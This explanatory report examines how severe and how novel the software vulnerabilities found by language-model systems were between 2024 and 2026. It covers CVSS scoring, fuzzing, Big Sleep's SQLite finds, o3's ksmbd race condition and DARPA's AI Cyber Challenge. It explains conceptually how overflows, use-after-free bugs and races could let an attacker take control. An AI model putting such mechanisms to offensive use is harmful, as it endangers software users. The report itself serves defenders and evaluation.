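# How severe and how new are the software vulnerabilities found by language models, 2024–2026?

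## What makes a vulnerability severe, exploitable or new?

A software vulnerability is a fault in a program that lets someone break a security guarantee the program is meant to give, such as by reading another user's messages or running commands on a stranger's machine. People have searched for such faults for decades by reading code and running programs on large numbers of test inputs. Since late 2024 they have also used systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can read and write computer code. These systems have reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, at first one at a time, as when Google's Big Sleep system found one in the database engine SQLite, and later by the thousand. The announcements often use words like "critical" and "zero-day". A zero-day is a vulnerability that, when someone finds or uses it, is unknown to the software's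 maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which reports to accept and fix. The term doesn't describe how severe the flaw is. Several other terms in this field also mean less than they seem to, so this section explains them.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any fault in a program, whether or not it matters for security. A calendar that prints the wrong weekday has a bug. A tool that crashes when its owner gives it a garbled settings file also has one, but the owner gains nothing by crashing their own tool. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, a fault is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading what should be secret, changing what should be protected or stopping what should be running.

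Whether a bug counts as a security bug depends a good deal on what access the attacker is assumed to have. In *Re*, Greg KH (2026) replied to draft guidance on this question on the mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Under the draft, an issue is not a security bug if the reporter must first undermine the system under attack, for instance by already holding root, the account with full control of the machine. In *Documentation*, a later version of the guidance, Tarreau (2026) explained that it was written because automated tools had increased the number of security reports, most of which should have been reported as regular bugs. The Linux kernel's *security bugs* page also classes most reports to the security team as regular bugs.

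Many serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. In languages such as C and C++, programmers must keep track of memory themselves, and they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a login program sets aside 16 bytes for a username and copies in whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types 17 characters, the program writes the last one into the next byte of memory, an error called an overflow. If that byte holds the flag that marks the user as an administrator, the overflow changes it.

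A use-after-free depends more on timing. For example, a chat server might keep a record for each connected user and release the memory when the user logs out, while another part of the server still holds the old address. If the server then reuses that memory for another user's record, the next write through the old address overwrites data in that record. An attacker who can choose what is stored there may be able to control what the program does.

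Logic flaws don't corrupt memory. For example, a photo site might check that a visitor has logged in before it deletes a picture, but not that the picture belongs to that visitor, so anyone with an account can delete anyone's photos. The site doesn't crash, so a tool that detects bugs only by their crashes will miss the flaw.

### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing, the best known of those tools, feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects, which makes it an obvious benchmark for any claim that an AI system found a vulnerability that existing automated tools had missed.

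To fuzz a hypothetical library that reads image files, someone first writes a harness, or fuzz target. The documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzing engine, defines this as a function that accepts an array of bytes. Here, the harness passes the bytes to the library as an image. The engine starts with sample images and alters them, for example by flipping bits or splicing pieces together. It runs the harness on each altered file, records which parts of the code the file reached, and keeps any file that reached code that no earlier file had reached as a starting point for further changes.

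That coverage feedback greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. Suppose every valid picture must start with the same four-byte signature. Blind guessing would hit it about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the library compares the signature one byte at a time, each correct byte makes it run new code, and the engine keeps the file that reached that code. Finding all four bytes then takes about a thousand guesses at the right positions.

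Many memory errors do no visible harm when they happen. The 17th byte of the username, for example, may fall into unused space. Engineers therefore usually build the program with a sanitizer, which checks the program's behaviour while it runs and reports faults. OSS-Fuzz uses Address Sanitizer by default, according to Google's *Glossary*, and supports others, including one for undefined behaviour and one for reads of memory the program never filled in. The input that caused the fault becomes the reproducer, a file that triggers the same bug again.

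According to Google's *Architecture* page, a maintainer or an outside volunteer writes the fuzz targets, and the service builds and runs them. When it finds a bug, it automatically files a report and copies the project's owners. After a developer fixes the bug, the service checks the fix and closes the issue. The issue becomes public once the fix passes that check or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first. None of these steps requires anyone to judge whether an attacker could use the bug.

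A crash proves that a particular input triggers a particular fault in the tested build of the program, when run through the test harness. This rules out many imaginary bugs, but it does not prove that an attacker could deliver the input. The harness may call an internal function directly, skipping a check that the real program always makes first. A crash also does not prove that an attacker could do anything beyond stopping the program. Some reported crashes may not even be real, as Google warns that Memory Sanitizer reports false crashes unless the engineer builds all of the program's code, including libraries, with it.

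The absence of a crash proves even less. A fuzzer cannot test code that no harness reaches, and coverage feedback shows which code ran but not whether it ran with the dangerous value. If the image library fails only when a picture's width exceeds 65,535, the fuzzer may run the faulty line millions of times with smaller widths and get no feedback that it is close to triggering the bug.

Static analysis examines the code without running it. An analyser might trace a length field from the file to the line that copies the data and flag the copy if it finds no size check. It can cover paths that no test has exercised, but its analysis is approximate, and it may raise a false alarm if it misses a check in another function. A human auditor also reads the code, but knows what it is for. Only someone who knows that users should be able to delete only their own photos can see what is wrong with the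 photo site. Audits are slow, though, and no auditor reads all the code. Language-model systems borrow from all of these methods. A model can read code for meaning, as an auditor does, and then, if its operators give it the tools, run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

### CVE records and severity scores

A vulnerability that becomes public usually gets a CVE record, an entry in the CVE Program's catalogue. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, often the software's own makers, assign the numbers. The CVE Program requires a record to name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it and link to a public reference. It does not require a severity score, or any statement of who or what found the flaw. The primary purpose, according to NVD's *Vulnerabilities* page, is to identify vulnerabilities uniquely and tie them to specific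 versions of software. (NVD is the US government's National Vulnerability Database.)

The bar for a CVE record is deliberately low. An authority that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can refer to the issue by one name. Anyone may dispute the record, and the authority can later mark it as disputed or reject it. The Linux kernel team assigns numbers even more freely. It reasons on its *CVEs* page that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. The team therefore gives a number to any relevant bugfix it identifies and leaves users to work out whether the flaw affects them, so a count of kernel CVEs is closer to a count of bugfixes than of usable attacks.

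Most of the industry rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the non-profit FIRST. Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern the attack: where the attacker can reach the flaw from, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another user must take part. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is about whether the damage crosses into a component under a different security authority, as when code escapes from a sandbox. The answers yield a base score from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The version matters when comparing labels, because under version 2 the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had no critical band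 and rated everything from 7.0 upwards as high.

Each answer has a fixed number attached. Where scope does not change and there is some damage, the calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. AV is the attack vector (where the attacker is), AC is the attack complexity, PR is the privileges required and UI is the user interaction.

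An invented example is an overflow in kernel code that handles shared files, which the analyst believes an attacker could use to take complete control of the machine. All three losses are high, which FIRST sets at 0.56 each, so Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The attack works reliably (AC = 0.77) and needs no help from another user (UI = 0.85).

If the attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine, the attack vector is local, worth 0.55, and the privileges required are low, worth 0.62. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83. Adding Impact gives 7.71, which rounds up to a score of 7.8, in the high band. If the attacker can instead reach the same faulty line from the network without an account, both values become 0.85. Exploitability rises to 3.89, the sum to 9.76 and the score to 9.8, near the top of the critical band. The code is the same in both cases,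 but a different judgement about who can reach it changes two of the eight answers and raises the score by two points.

| Judgement about the same overflow | Impact | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local account needed, full control | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 (high) |
| Network, account needed, full control | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 (high) |
| Network, no account, full control | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 (critical) |
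| Local account needed, crash only | 3.60 | 1.83 | 5.5 (medium) |
| Network, no account, crash only | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) |

The two crash-only rows show a second judgement that matters about as much. If the analyst thinks the overflow can only crash the machine, they score the confidentiality and integrity impacts as none, and the total falls by more than two points. FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, but it also defines the base score as a reasonable worst case. These instructions can conflict when a memory-safety bug has crashed a program but nobody has yet tried to exploit it, so two competent analysts can give it different scores.

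The base score omits some things a system's owner would want to know. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, the analyst must assume that configuration, so a flaw in an optional component that few people switch on is scored as though the component were on. The analyst also rates the attack vector as "Network" even if the attacker must already be inside a company's intranet. FIRST provides an environmental score for adjusting the result to a particular installation, but organisations typically publish only the base score.

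CVSS scores are also based on expert opinion, although they look like measurements. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains that the committee behind CVSS first sorted some real vulnerabilities into severity levels by expert opinion, then hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the result. Mell, Spring and colleagues had twelve committee members rank 66 common types of vulnerability. The official scores were on average only 0.13 points from a scale fully consistent with those rankings, so the equation does reproduce the experts' opinion. But the researchers accept the criticism that the arithmetic has no independent justification, and defend the scores as a way to rank flaws. A score of 9.8 therefore doesn't mean that a flaw is a quarter worse than one scored 7.8.

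A score of 9.8 is also common. Mell and colleagues counted 73,446 vulnerabilities with version 3.1 scores in the NVD's data for January 2021. The most frequent set of answers, which gives our network example its 9.8, applied to 9,979 of them, or nearly 14 per cent. The local-account version applied to another 4,378.

Many projects prefer their own severity scale. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reserves its top grade for flaws that affect common configurations and that attackers are likely to exploit. The CVSS base score leaves out both considerations. A maintainer can therefore rate a flaw "low" while a database lists it as "high", without either rating being based on a mistake about the code.

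### The ladder of evidence

A severity score describes what a flaw would allow if its description is correct. CVSS gives little weight to how well that description has been established. Its optional "temporal" multipliers for the state of exploit code and confidence in the report lower the score only slightly. With no fix available, the 9.8 flaw above still scores 8.3 when no exploit exists (× 0.91) and there is little confidence in the report (× 0.92). The local version, also without a fix, scores lower, at 7.6, even when it is confirmed and has an exploit that works in most situations (× 0.97).

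It makes more sense to separate severity from evidence, and to ask which of the following levels each finding has reached.

| Rung | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A model or tool has reported a flaw; no person has checked it | Whether the flaw exists |
| Reproduced | Someone has triggered the fault with a proof of concept, an input or script that usually just causes a crash | Whether a real attacker could reach it |
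| Accepted | The maintainer agrees that the fault is real and says whether it is a vulnerability | How much harm it could do |
| Fixed | The project has changed the code | Whether users have installed the change |
| Shown exploitable | Someone has built an exploit, code that gains an attacker something useful | Whether it works outside the test conditions |
| Exploited in the wild | Real attackers have used the flaw against real targets | How many victims there were |

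Findings do not always progress in this order. Attackers may use a flaw before its maintainer has heard of it, and maintainers fix many bugs for which nobody ever writes an exploit. A fix is good evidence that something was wrong with the code but fairly poor evidence of danger, because careful maintainers fix harmless overflows too. Maintainers may also accept a report as a bug without agreeing that it is a vulnerability, so a count of accepted reports may mix the two.

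The hardest step is usually turning a reproduced crash into an exploit. The attacker has to control what the program writes and where, and must often get past defences such as the random placement of programs in memory. In a browser, an exploit may give the attacker control only inside a sandbox, and getting out takes another vulnerability. Test conditions matter because an exploit that works with these defences turned off shows that the flaw is more than a crash, but not that ordinary users are at risk.

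### Three meanings of "new"

The weakest claim of novelty is that nobody had reported the flaw before. This is what "zero-day" conveys, and it is fairly easy to check against a project's records, provided that any earlier reports reached the project. This kind of novelty can be short-lived. The kernel guidance quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* advises treating AI-assisted findings as public because they "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers". If several people with similar models find the same flaw in the same week, being first means little, and attackers may well have found it too.

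A stronger claim is that earlier tools and auditors had missed the flaw. The age of the code is often weak evidence for this, since a bug may survive for twenty years because it is subtle or because nobody looked. To distinguish these cases, one has to know whether any fuzzing harness reached the faulty code, which sanitizer was running, whether the inputs could take the form that triggers the fault, and how long the fuzzer ran. A project's participation in OSS-Fuzz does not establish any of this, because the service tests only what someone has written a target for. Human audits may likewise have covered a different part of the program.

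The most ambitious claim to novelty is that a flaw is of a new kind. Most flaws belong to known kinds. CVE records normally classify flaws by a standard list of weakness types, so a newly discovered overflow is still classified as an overflow. Much productive work consists of variant analysis, the search for flaws that resemble one already found or fixed, which yields unreported vulnerabilities of familiar kinds. New kinds do occasionally appear, and the CVE Program allows for them. Its examples include older cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computing power grew, even though their code had not changed.

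## How deep were the first finds, in SQLite and the Linux kernel?

The first vulnerabilities publicly credited to language models came one at a time, and three became well known. Google found two in SQLite with its Big Sleep system, and a researcher found one in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model. All three were real bugs that the maintainers fixed. They differ considerably in how much help the model had, what an attacker could have done with them, and in what sense they were new.

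### An unreleased bug in SQLite

SQLite is a small database engine that programmers build into other software, including web browsers. In November 2024 Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a memory-safety bug in it. Big Sleep is a joint project with Google DeepMind that grew out of Project Naptime, a framework for vulnerability research with language models. Big Sleep gives the model some of a human researcher's tools, such as a code browser and a debugger. The team believed the SQLite find was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown and exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. The claim depends on the word "exploitable", because a team in a DARPA competition had found a less serious SQLite bug earlier that year. That earlier find gave Google the idea of testing Big Sleep on SQLite.

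The bug was in generate_series, a SQLite feature that produces a list of numbers, say from 1 to 10, which the user can query like a table. When a query sets a condition on a column, SQLite passes that column's number to a planning function in the feature's code. The function subtracts 1 and uses the result to pick a slot in a short array. This step was written only for columns 1, 2 and 3, which give slots 0, 1 and 2. But a query can also set a condition on the rowid, SQLite's own number for each row, and SQLite gives the rowid the special column number −1. Subtracting 1 gives −2, so the function writes to memory two places before the array begins, an error called a stack buffer underflow.

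In Google's tests, the stray write changed half of a memory address that the program was about to use. The researchers called this "likely exploitable" and said the effect depends on how the program is compiled. They did not publish an exploit. The code they printed suggests that an attacker would have little control, because the function writes only the condition's position in a list, a small whole number.

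The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent each remaining change with the developer's note on it. They then asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain unfixed. They chose this approach, called variant analysis, because a concrete starting point makes the task much less open-ended. In the successful run, the starting point was a large change to the way SQLite plans certain queries, and the bug was only loosely related to it. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* instead described the starting point as a recently patched vulnerability.

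The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, found the flaw indirectly. It began with a vague theory that two other functions mishandled query conditions. Its first test failed because the build lacked an extension the test needed. It looked for a substitute, picked generate_series, and eventually produced a crash in a function it had not set out to examine. After the crash, it explained the cause accurately and wrote a one-line query that triggers the flaw. Google Project Zero compared this to the work of human researchers, who often look for one bug and find another.

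SQLite's developers had already written an assertion that the slot number must be between 0 and 2. An assertion is a check that stops a test build of the program if an assumption is false. Google gave the agent a build with these checks switched on, so the agent had to find an input that broke a stated assumption, which is easier than noticing an unstated one. The announcement describes only the run that worked and doesn't include the number of changes the team tried, failed runs or false reports, so readers can't work out a success rate.

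SQLite is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, but the existing fuzzing harnesses were very unlikely to catch this bug. The one that OSS-Fuzz used did not include generate_series. Another contained a version of the faulty function from before the bug existed. A third setup could have reached the bug, but few people seem to have used it.

The researchers then tried to find the bug with AFL, a well-known fuzzing engine, on the same command-line program they had given the agent. They checked that the starting examples contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid". After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary did not help much. Coverage feedback gave AFL little guidance, and the team concluded that it would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query.

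This result is weaker than it may sound. A machine with 32 processor cores can complete 150 CPU-hours in under five hours, while OSS-Fuzz runs continuously. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, as the researchers admitted, because most of the inputs it generates are invalid queries that SQLite rejects at once. They thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be "at least as effective" as their agent at finding vulnerabilities.

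The developers fixed the bug on the day Google reported it, in early October 2024, before it appeared in an official release. No users were at risk, but earlier tools and auditors had also had little time to find it. Even in a release, the bug would have had limited reach because the crash occurred in the source file of SQLite's command-line shell. SQLite's developers label comparable bugs in the shell's extensions "Not a bug in the core SQLite library", and their list of CVE records had no entry for this one as of September 2025.

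### A flaw that attackers already had

Google's other well-known SQLite find, CVE-2025-6965, was in released software. In July 2025 Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had discovered the flaw, which he described as critical, "known only to threat actors" and at risk of being exploited. Walker believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

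The bug is a familiar kind of arithmetic mistake. Coopersmith (2025) quoted Google's technical report on it in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list. The bug affects aggregate queries, which calculate things like totals and averages. SQLite numbers the columns that such a query refers to, and at one point it stores the number in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. If the program tries to store 32,768, it gets −32,768 instead. It later uses this negative number as a position in an array, so it reads and then writes memory far outside the array. Google calls this a truncation, while SQLite's developers call it an integer overflow. No ordinary application would send a query that refers to more than 32,767 different columns, so an attacker would have to write one on purpose.

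Google and the SQLite developers described the consequences differently. Google rated the flaw "High" and wrote that exploiting it could lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run their own code on someone else's machine. In their entry, the SQLite developers mention only a read past the end of an array, and only by an attacker who can already inject any SQL statement. They argue that people can ignore most CVE records about SQLite because the attacker needs this ability. Someone who can run any SQL can already freeze the application with a legal query, so a bug that only lets them crash it gives them nothing new. That is a good argument about crashes, but it is less convincing for CVE-2025-6965 if Google is right that the program also writes outside the array, because corrupted memory might let an attacker take over the application that uses the database.

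SQLite and Google also give different dates. According to SQLite, the developers fixed the flaw on 27 June 2025 and released the fix on 28 June. According to Google, the company reported the flaw on 28 June and the developers fixed it on 30 June. Nobody has explained the discrepancy, but the repair was very fast by either account.

Walker called the flaw critical, but Google scored it 7.2 under version 4.0 of CVSS, which is in the high band, below critical, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025). Google also assigned the CVE number itself and set the optional supplier urgency field to "green", meaning reduced urgency. *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed a version 3 score of 9.8 alongside Google's 7.2. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025) shows that NVD's version 3.1 score was 7.7 by June 2026.

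Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* also gives the flaw a score of 7.7. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, classed the flaw as "Important rather than Critical" because an attacker must submit carefully built SQL, and most applications that contain SQLite tightly control their input. Red Hat also knew of no evidence that anyone could use the flaw to run code.

The vulnerability was a zero-day in the ordinary sense, since SQLite's maintainers did not know about it. But if Google is right, somebody else had found it first. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that the attackers "knew about and had every intention of using" the vulnerability. Joyce heads Google's threat intelligence group, so this is the company's considered position. It makes the find valuable to defenders, but it also means the flaw is not evidence that a model can find what skilled people cannot.

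Big Sleep also had leads to work from. A Google spokesperson gave the fullest account in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day, but could not immediately tell which flaw it was. They passed these "limited indicators", as the spokesperson called them, to colleagues who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce added that a human would have had to go through two versions of open-source code by hand to do the same. The official record credits the find to Vlad Stolyarov, a Google threat analyst, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". That seems fairer than Walker's statement that the agent "discovered" the flaw.

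How much the agent contributed depends on how specific the clues were. It had to search a large and well-tested program if they pointed to SQLite in general, but the search was short if they pointed to aggregate queries. Google declined to describe the clues or name the attackers, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the clues were or check that the flaw Big Sleep isolated was the one the attackers had.

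SQLite's developers had already fixed a flaw of this type, an integer overflow leading to a bad array read, in March 2023. Their list describes that earlier flaw, CVE-2025-7458, in exactly the same words as CVE-2025-6965, though this doesn't prove that the two have a common cause.

Some later evidence bears on whether Google cut the attack off. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds notes on exploitation to CVE records. CIRCL's copy of the record for this flaw shows that CISA's note changed from "none" in July 2025 to "poc", for proof of concept, in April 2026. In June 2026 Google published fixes for Android, including one for CVE-2025-48595. The Hacker News (2026) described it as an integer overflow with a score of 8.4 that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges on the phone. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026), Google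 indicated that it might be under "limited, targeted exploitation", and CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the next day.

A post that CIRCL (2026) collected connects the two flaws. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, had said that the exploited flaw was in SQLite and that SQLite had patched it in July 2025. The post's writer looked up the patch and found that it was for CVE-2025-6965. Google has not confirmed the connection, and the post gives the Android flaw a slightly different number, CVE-2025-48615, so the connection is only a plausible inference.

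If the inference is right, it supports Google's claim that attackers wanted this flaw and weakens Red Hat's view that nobody was known to have used it to run code. It also suggests that "cut it off beforehand" is too strong, because SQLite's fix would have protected only the devices that received it, and many Android phones get patches late. The inference would not show whether the attackers of 2026 were the ones Google had seen in 2025, since anyone can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixed.

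### A race in the kernel's file server

The account of the kernel find includes a count of how often the model failed, which both SQLite announcements lack. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, described an experiment on ksmbd, an optional part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He used o3 through its programming interface and built no agent around it. The model could not run code or look up other files, and it wrote its report from the text he gave it.

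Heelan had already found several flaws in ksmbd by auditing it by hand, and he used one of them, CVE-2025-37778, to test o3. It is a use-after-free in the code that handles "session setup", the request a computer sends to log in to the file server. If the session is already valid, the server frees the record of the logged-in user. This is safe only if later code replaces the record or never uses it again, and an attacker can make the server use the freed record. Heelan considered the flaw "not trivial", but thought he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

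He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, made up of the session setup code, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. He ran the same prompt 100 times. By his count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and there were 28 false positives. He doesn't explain why these add up to 102, but perhaps some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. These rates are now out of date. By late 2026 the leading models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and systems built on them report thousands of vulnerabilities.

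A success rate of 8 per cent is more useful than it looks if the attempt can be repeated. If the runs are independent, 30 of them have about a 92 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once. But those 30 runs would also produce around eight false reports and two or three correct ones, and a person would have to tell them apart. In reply to a reader, Heelan suggested treating language models like fuzzers, as something that samples from a distribution. He argued that with a reliable way to check the results, it would not matter if 99 per cent of them were nonsense, but in this experiment he was the only check.

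Heelan then made the task harder by including the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines in all. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But when Heelan read the other reports, he found one that described a similar flaw he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

#### How the race works

The new flaw was also a use-after-free, but in the code for logging off. SMB allows two connections to share one session, so a laptop might log in once and connect to the file server over both a cable and Wi-Fi. The server keeps one record of the user for that session and can process requests from the two connections at the same time, in separate threads.

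Suppose the laptop sends a request over Wi-Fi. The server records that the session is in use, but not that the user record inside it is. Meanwhile, the laptop logs off over the cable. The server waits for unfinished requests on the cable connection, but not on the Wi-Fi connection. It releases the user record, then erases the record's stored address. If the thread handling the Wi-Fi request reads the address just before the server erases it, the thread uses memory that the server has already released. If it reads just after, it finds no address and crashes. Programmers call this kind of bug a race because the result depends on which thread acts first.

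In o3's report, almost any request on the second connection could collide with the logoff. The official description in NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) gives a more specific example of the same mechanism, in which the second connection has sent a session setup request to join the session that the server is closing.

Flaws like this are hard to find by testing, because the program fails only if two events happen at almost the same moment. They are also hard to spot by reading the code, because each piece looks sensible on its own. Here, the logoff code even erases the old address, which is good practice. You have to know that a second connection can share the session to see the problem. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a flaw of this kind before. Of the three early finds, this is the best evidence that a model could reason about how distant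 parts of a program interact.

#### What Heelan had chosen beforehand

Still, Heelan had narrowed the search a great deal before giving o3 any code. He chose ksmbd, where he already knew there were flaws. He told the model to look for use-after-free bugs and explained how ksmbd works and what an attacker could do. For the smaller test, he used his knowledge of one flaw to decide how much code to include, choosing three levels of function calls because that was how much was needed to understand it. He also asked o3 to report nothing rather than a false positive, though he had not tested whether this instruction helped.

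The larger test was less tailored, since it covered all the request types and Heelan could not have steered o3 towards a logoff flaw that he did not know existed. But the new flaw closely resembled the old one. In both, the server releases the same user record while another part of the program may still need it. A reader commented under the post that this made the find unsurprising. That is a fair point about novelty, because the find was another case of variant analysis, although an unplanned one. The flaw was still real, and Heelan had missed it while auditing the same code by hand.

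Heelan also realised from the report that his own fix for the session setup flaw was not enough. He had proposed erasing the stored address after releasing the record, but the logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable. Some of o3's reports on the older flaw contained the same mistake, while others noted that a second connection would defeat the fix. The incomplete fix later received its own CVE number, CVE-2025-37924, and the description in CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) matches the gap Heelan described.

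#### Remote or local?

Heelan's title calls the flaw "remote", but the people who score vulnerabilities have not agreed on that. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* sets out three assessments side by side:

| Assessment | Where the attacker is | Attack complexity | Assumed damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Local | High | Crash only | 4.7 |
| NVD | Local | Low | Full control | 7.8 |
| CVE Program's site | Network | Low | Full control | 8.8 |

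The 7.8 and 8.8 scores differ only in where the attacker is, as with the invented kernel overflow in the previous section. Red Hat marks its score as preliminary. Oracle's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) also gives 4.7 and rates the impact "Low". The history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) lists a change in the site's score from 5.5 in May 2025 to 4.7 in June and 7.8 in November.

Heelan has the better case that the attack can come over the network. ksmbd answers requests from other computers, and everything in o3's description happens through such requests. The assessments with a "local" rating give no reason for it. Red Hat's "high" rating for complexity also seems right, since an attack that depends on winning a race normally counts as complex. None of the three assessments combines a network attack with high complexity. Under the version 3.1 formula, that combination scores 7.5 if an attacker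 with an ordinary account can gain full control, and 5.3 if the attacker can only cause a crash. The more accurate score depends on whether anyone can turn the flaw into an exploit.

Heelan did not show that anyone could exploit CVE-2025-37899. His post contains no exploit and shows no crash. The claim that the flaw leads to "arbitrary code execution in kernel context" comes from o3's report, and o3 had no means of testing it. The kernel developers accepted and fixed the flaw, but they did not need a working attack to do so.

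Other sources disagree about whether an exploit exists. Cybersecurity Help's *Use-after-free in Linux kernel* (2025), which treats the flaw as remote, reported in May that no public exploit was available. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) labels it "Exploit Available" because its index lists two public references. An index entry does not establish that the code it refers to works, or that it does more than crash the server. The same page gives the flaw an EPSS score of 0.05 per cent. EPSS is a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. For CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw that Google says attackers already had, the score in July 2026 was 73 per cent.

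## What real flaws did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge turn up?

In the SQLite and ksmbd work, people chose where the model should look, and with ksmbd a person also had to sort the good reports from the bad. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), programs had to do both jobs without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Each team built a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs software flaws. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

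### How the contest worked

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They had access to the contest's database and the code of all seven systems. One of them, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team, Team Atlanta, so they were not complete outsiders.

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. They modelled most of these flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training. The final had 63 planted flaws in 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 projects in C or Java.

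In 16 of the challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program, and any flaw counted, including one that nobody had planted. In the other 32, it had six hours and also received a set of recent changes to the code, similar to those Google gave Big Sleep. lkmidas (2025), a contestant, explained that only flaws that the changes had introduced or exposed could earn points in these challenges. Eight challenges contained no planted flaws and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

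To get points for a find, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave when run through a fuzzing harness. Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, so the systems didn't need to write their own. All the projects were in Google's OSS-Fuzz service, some only because the organisers had added them for the contest. The contest called a successful input a "proof of vulnerability", but it only puts a find on the "reproduced" rung of the ladder of evidence. The systems didn't have to build exploits, so the contest could not show what an attacker would gain from any of the finds.

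An input of this kind earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, and both values fell to half by the deadline. Systems could also score by judging reports from static analysers and by correctly matching inputs to patches. To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 per cent of its points. This mild penalty probably understates the burden that inaccurate reports place on volunteers who have to read them.

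Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. During a round, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved model services and whatever was needed to build the systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its system.

### The planted flaws

In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 22 of 59 and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the total to 63. According to the corrected announcement, the teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they found, but 43 is 68 per cent of all 63 planted flaws and about 80 per cent of the 54 found.

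These totals combine seven systems, and a single system found far fewer flaws. The fourth-place team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain), reported that its system found 28 flaws, six of them real, leaving 22 that were planted.

The average cost of $152 per task that DARPA reported is for one successful submission of any kind, whether an input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle linking them. The seven teams together spent about $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws that DARPA announced, including the patches.

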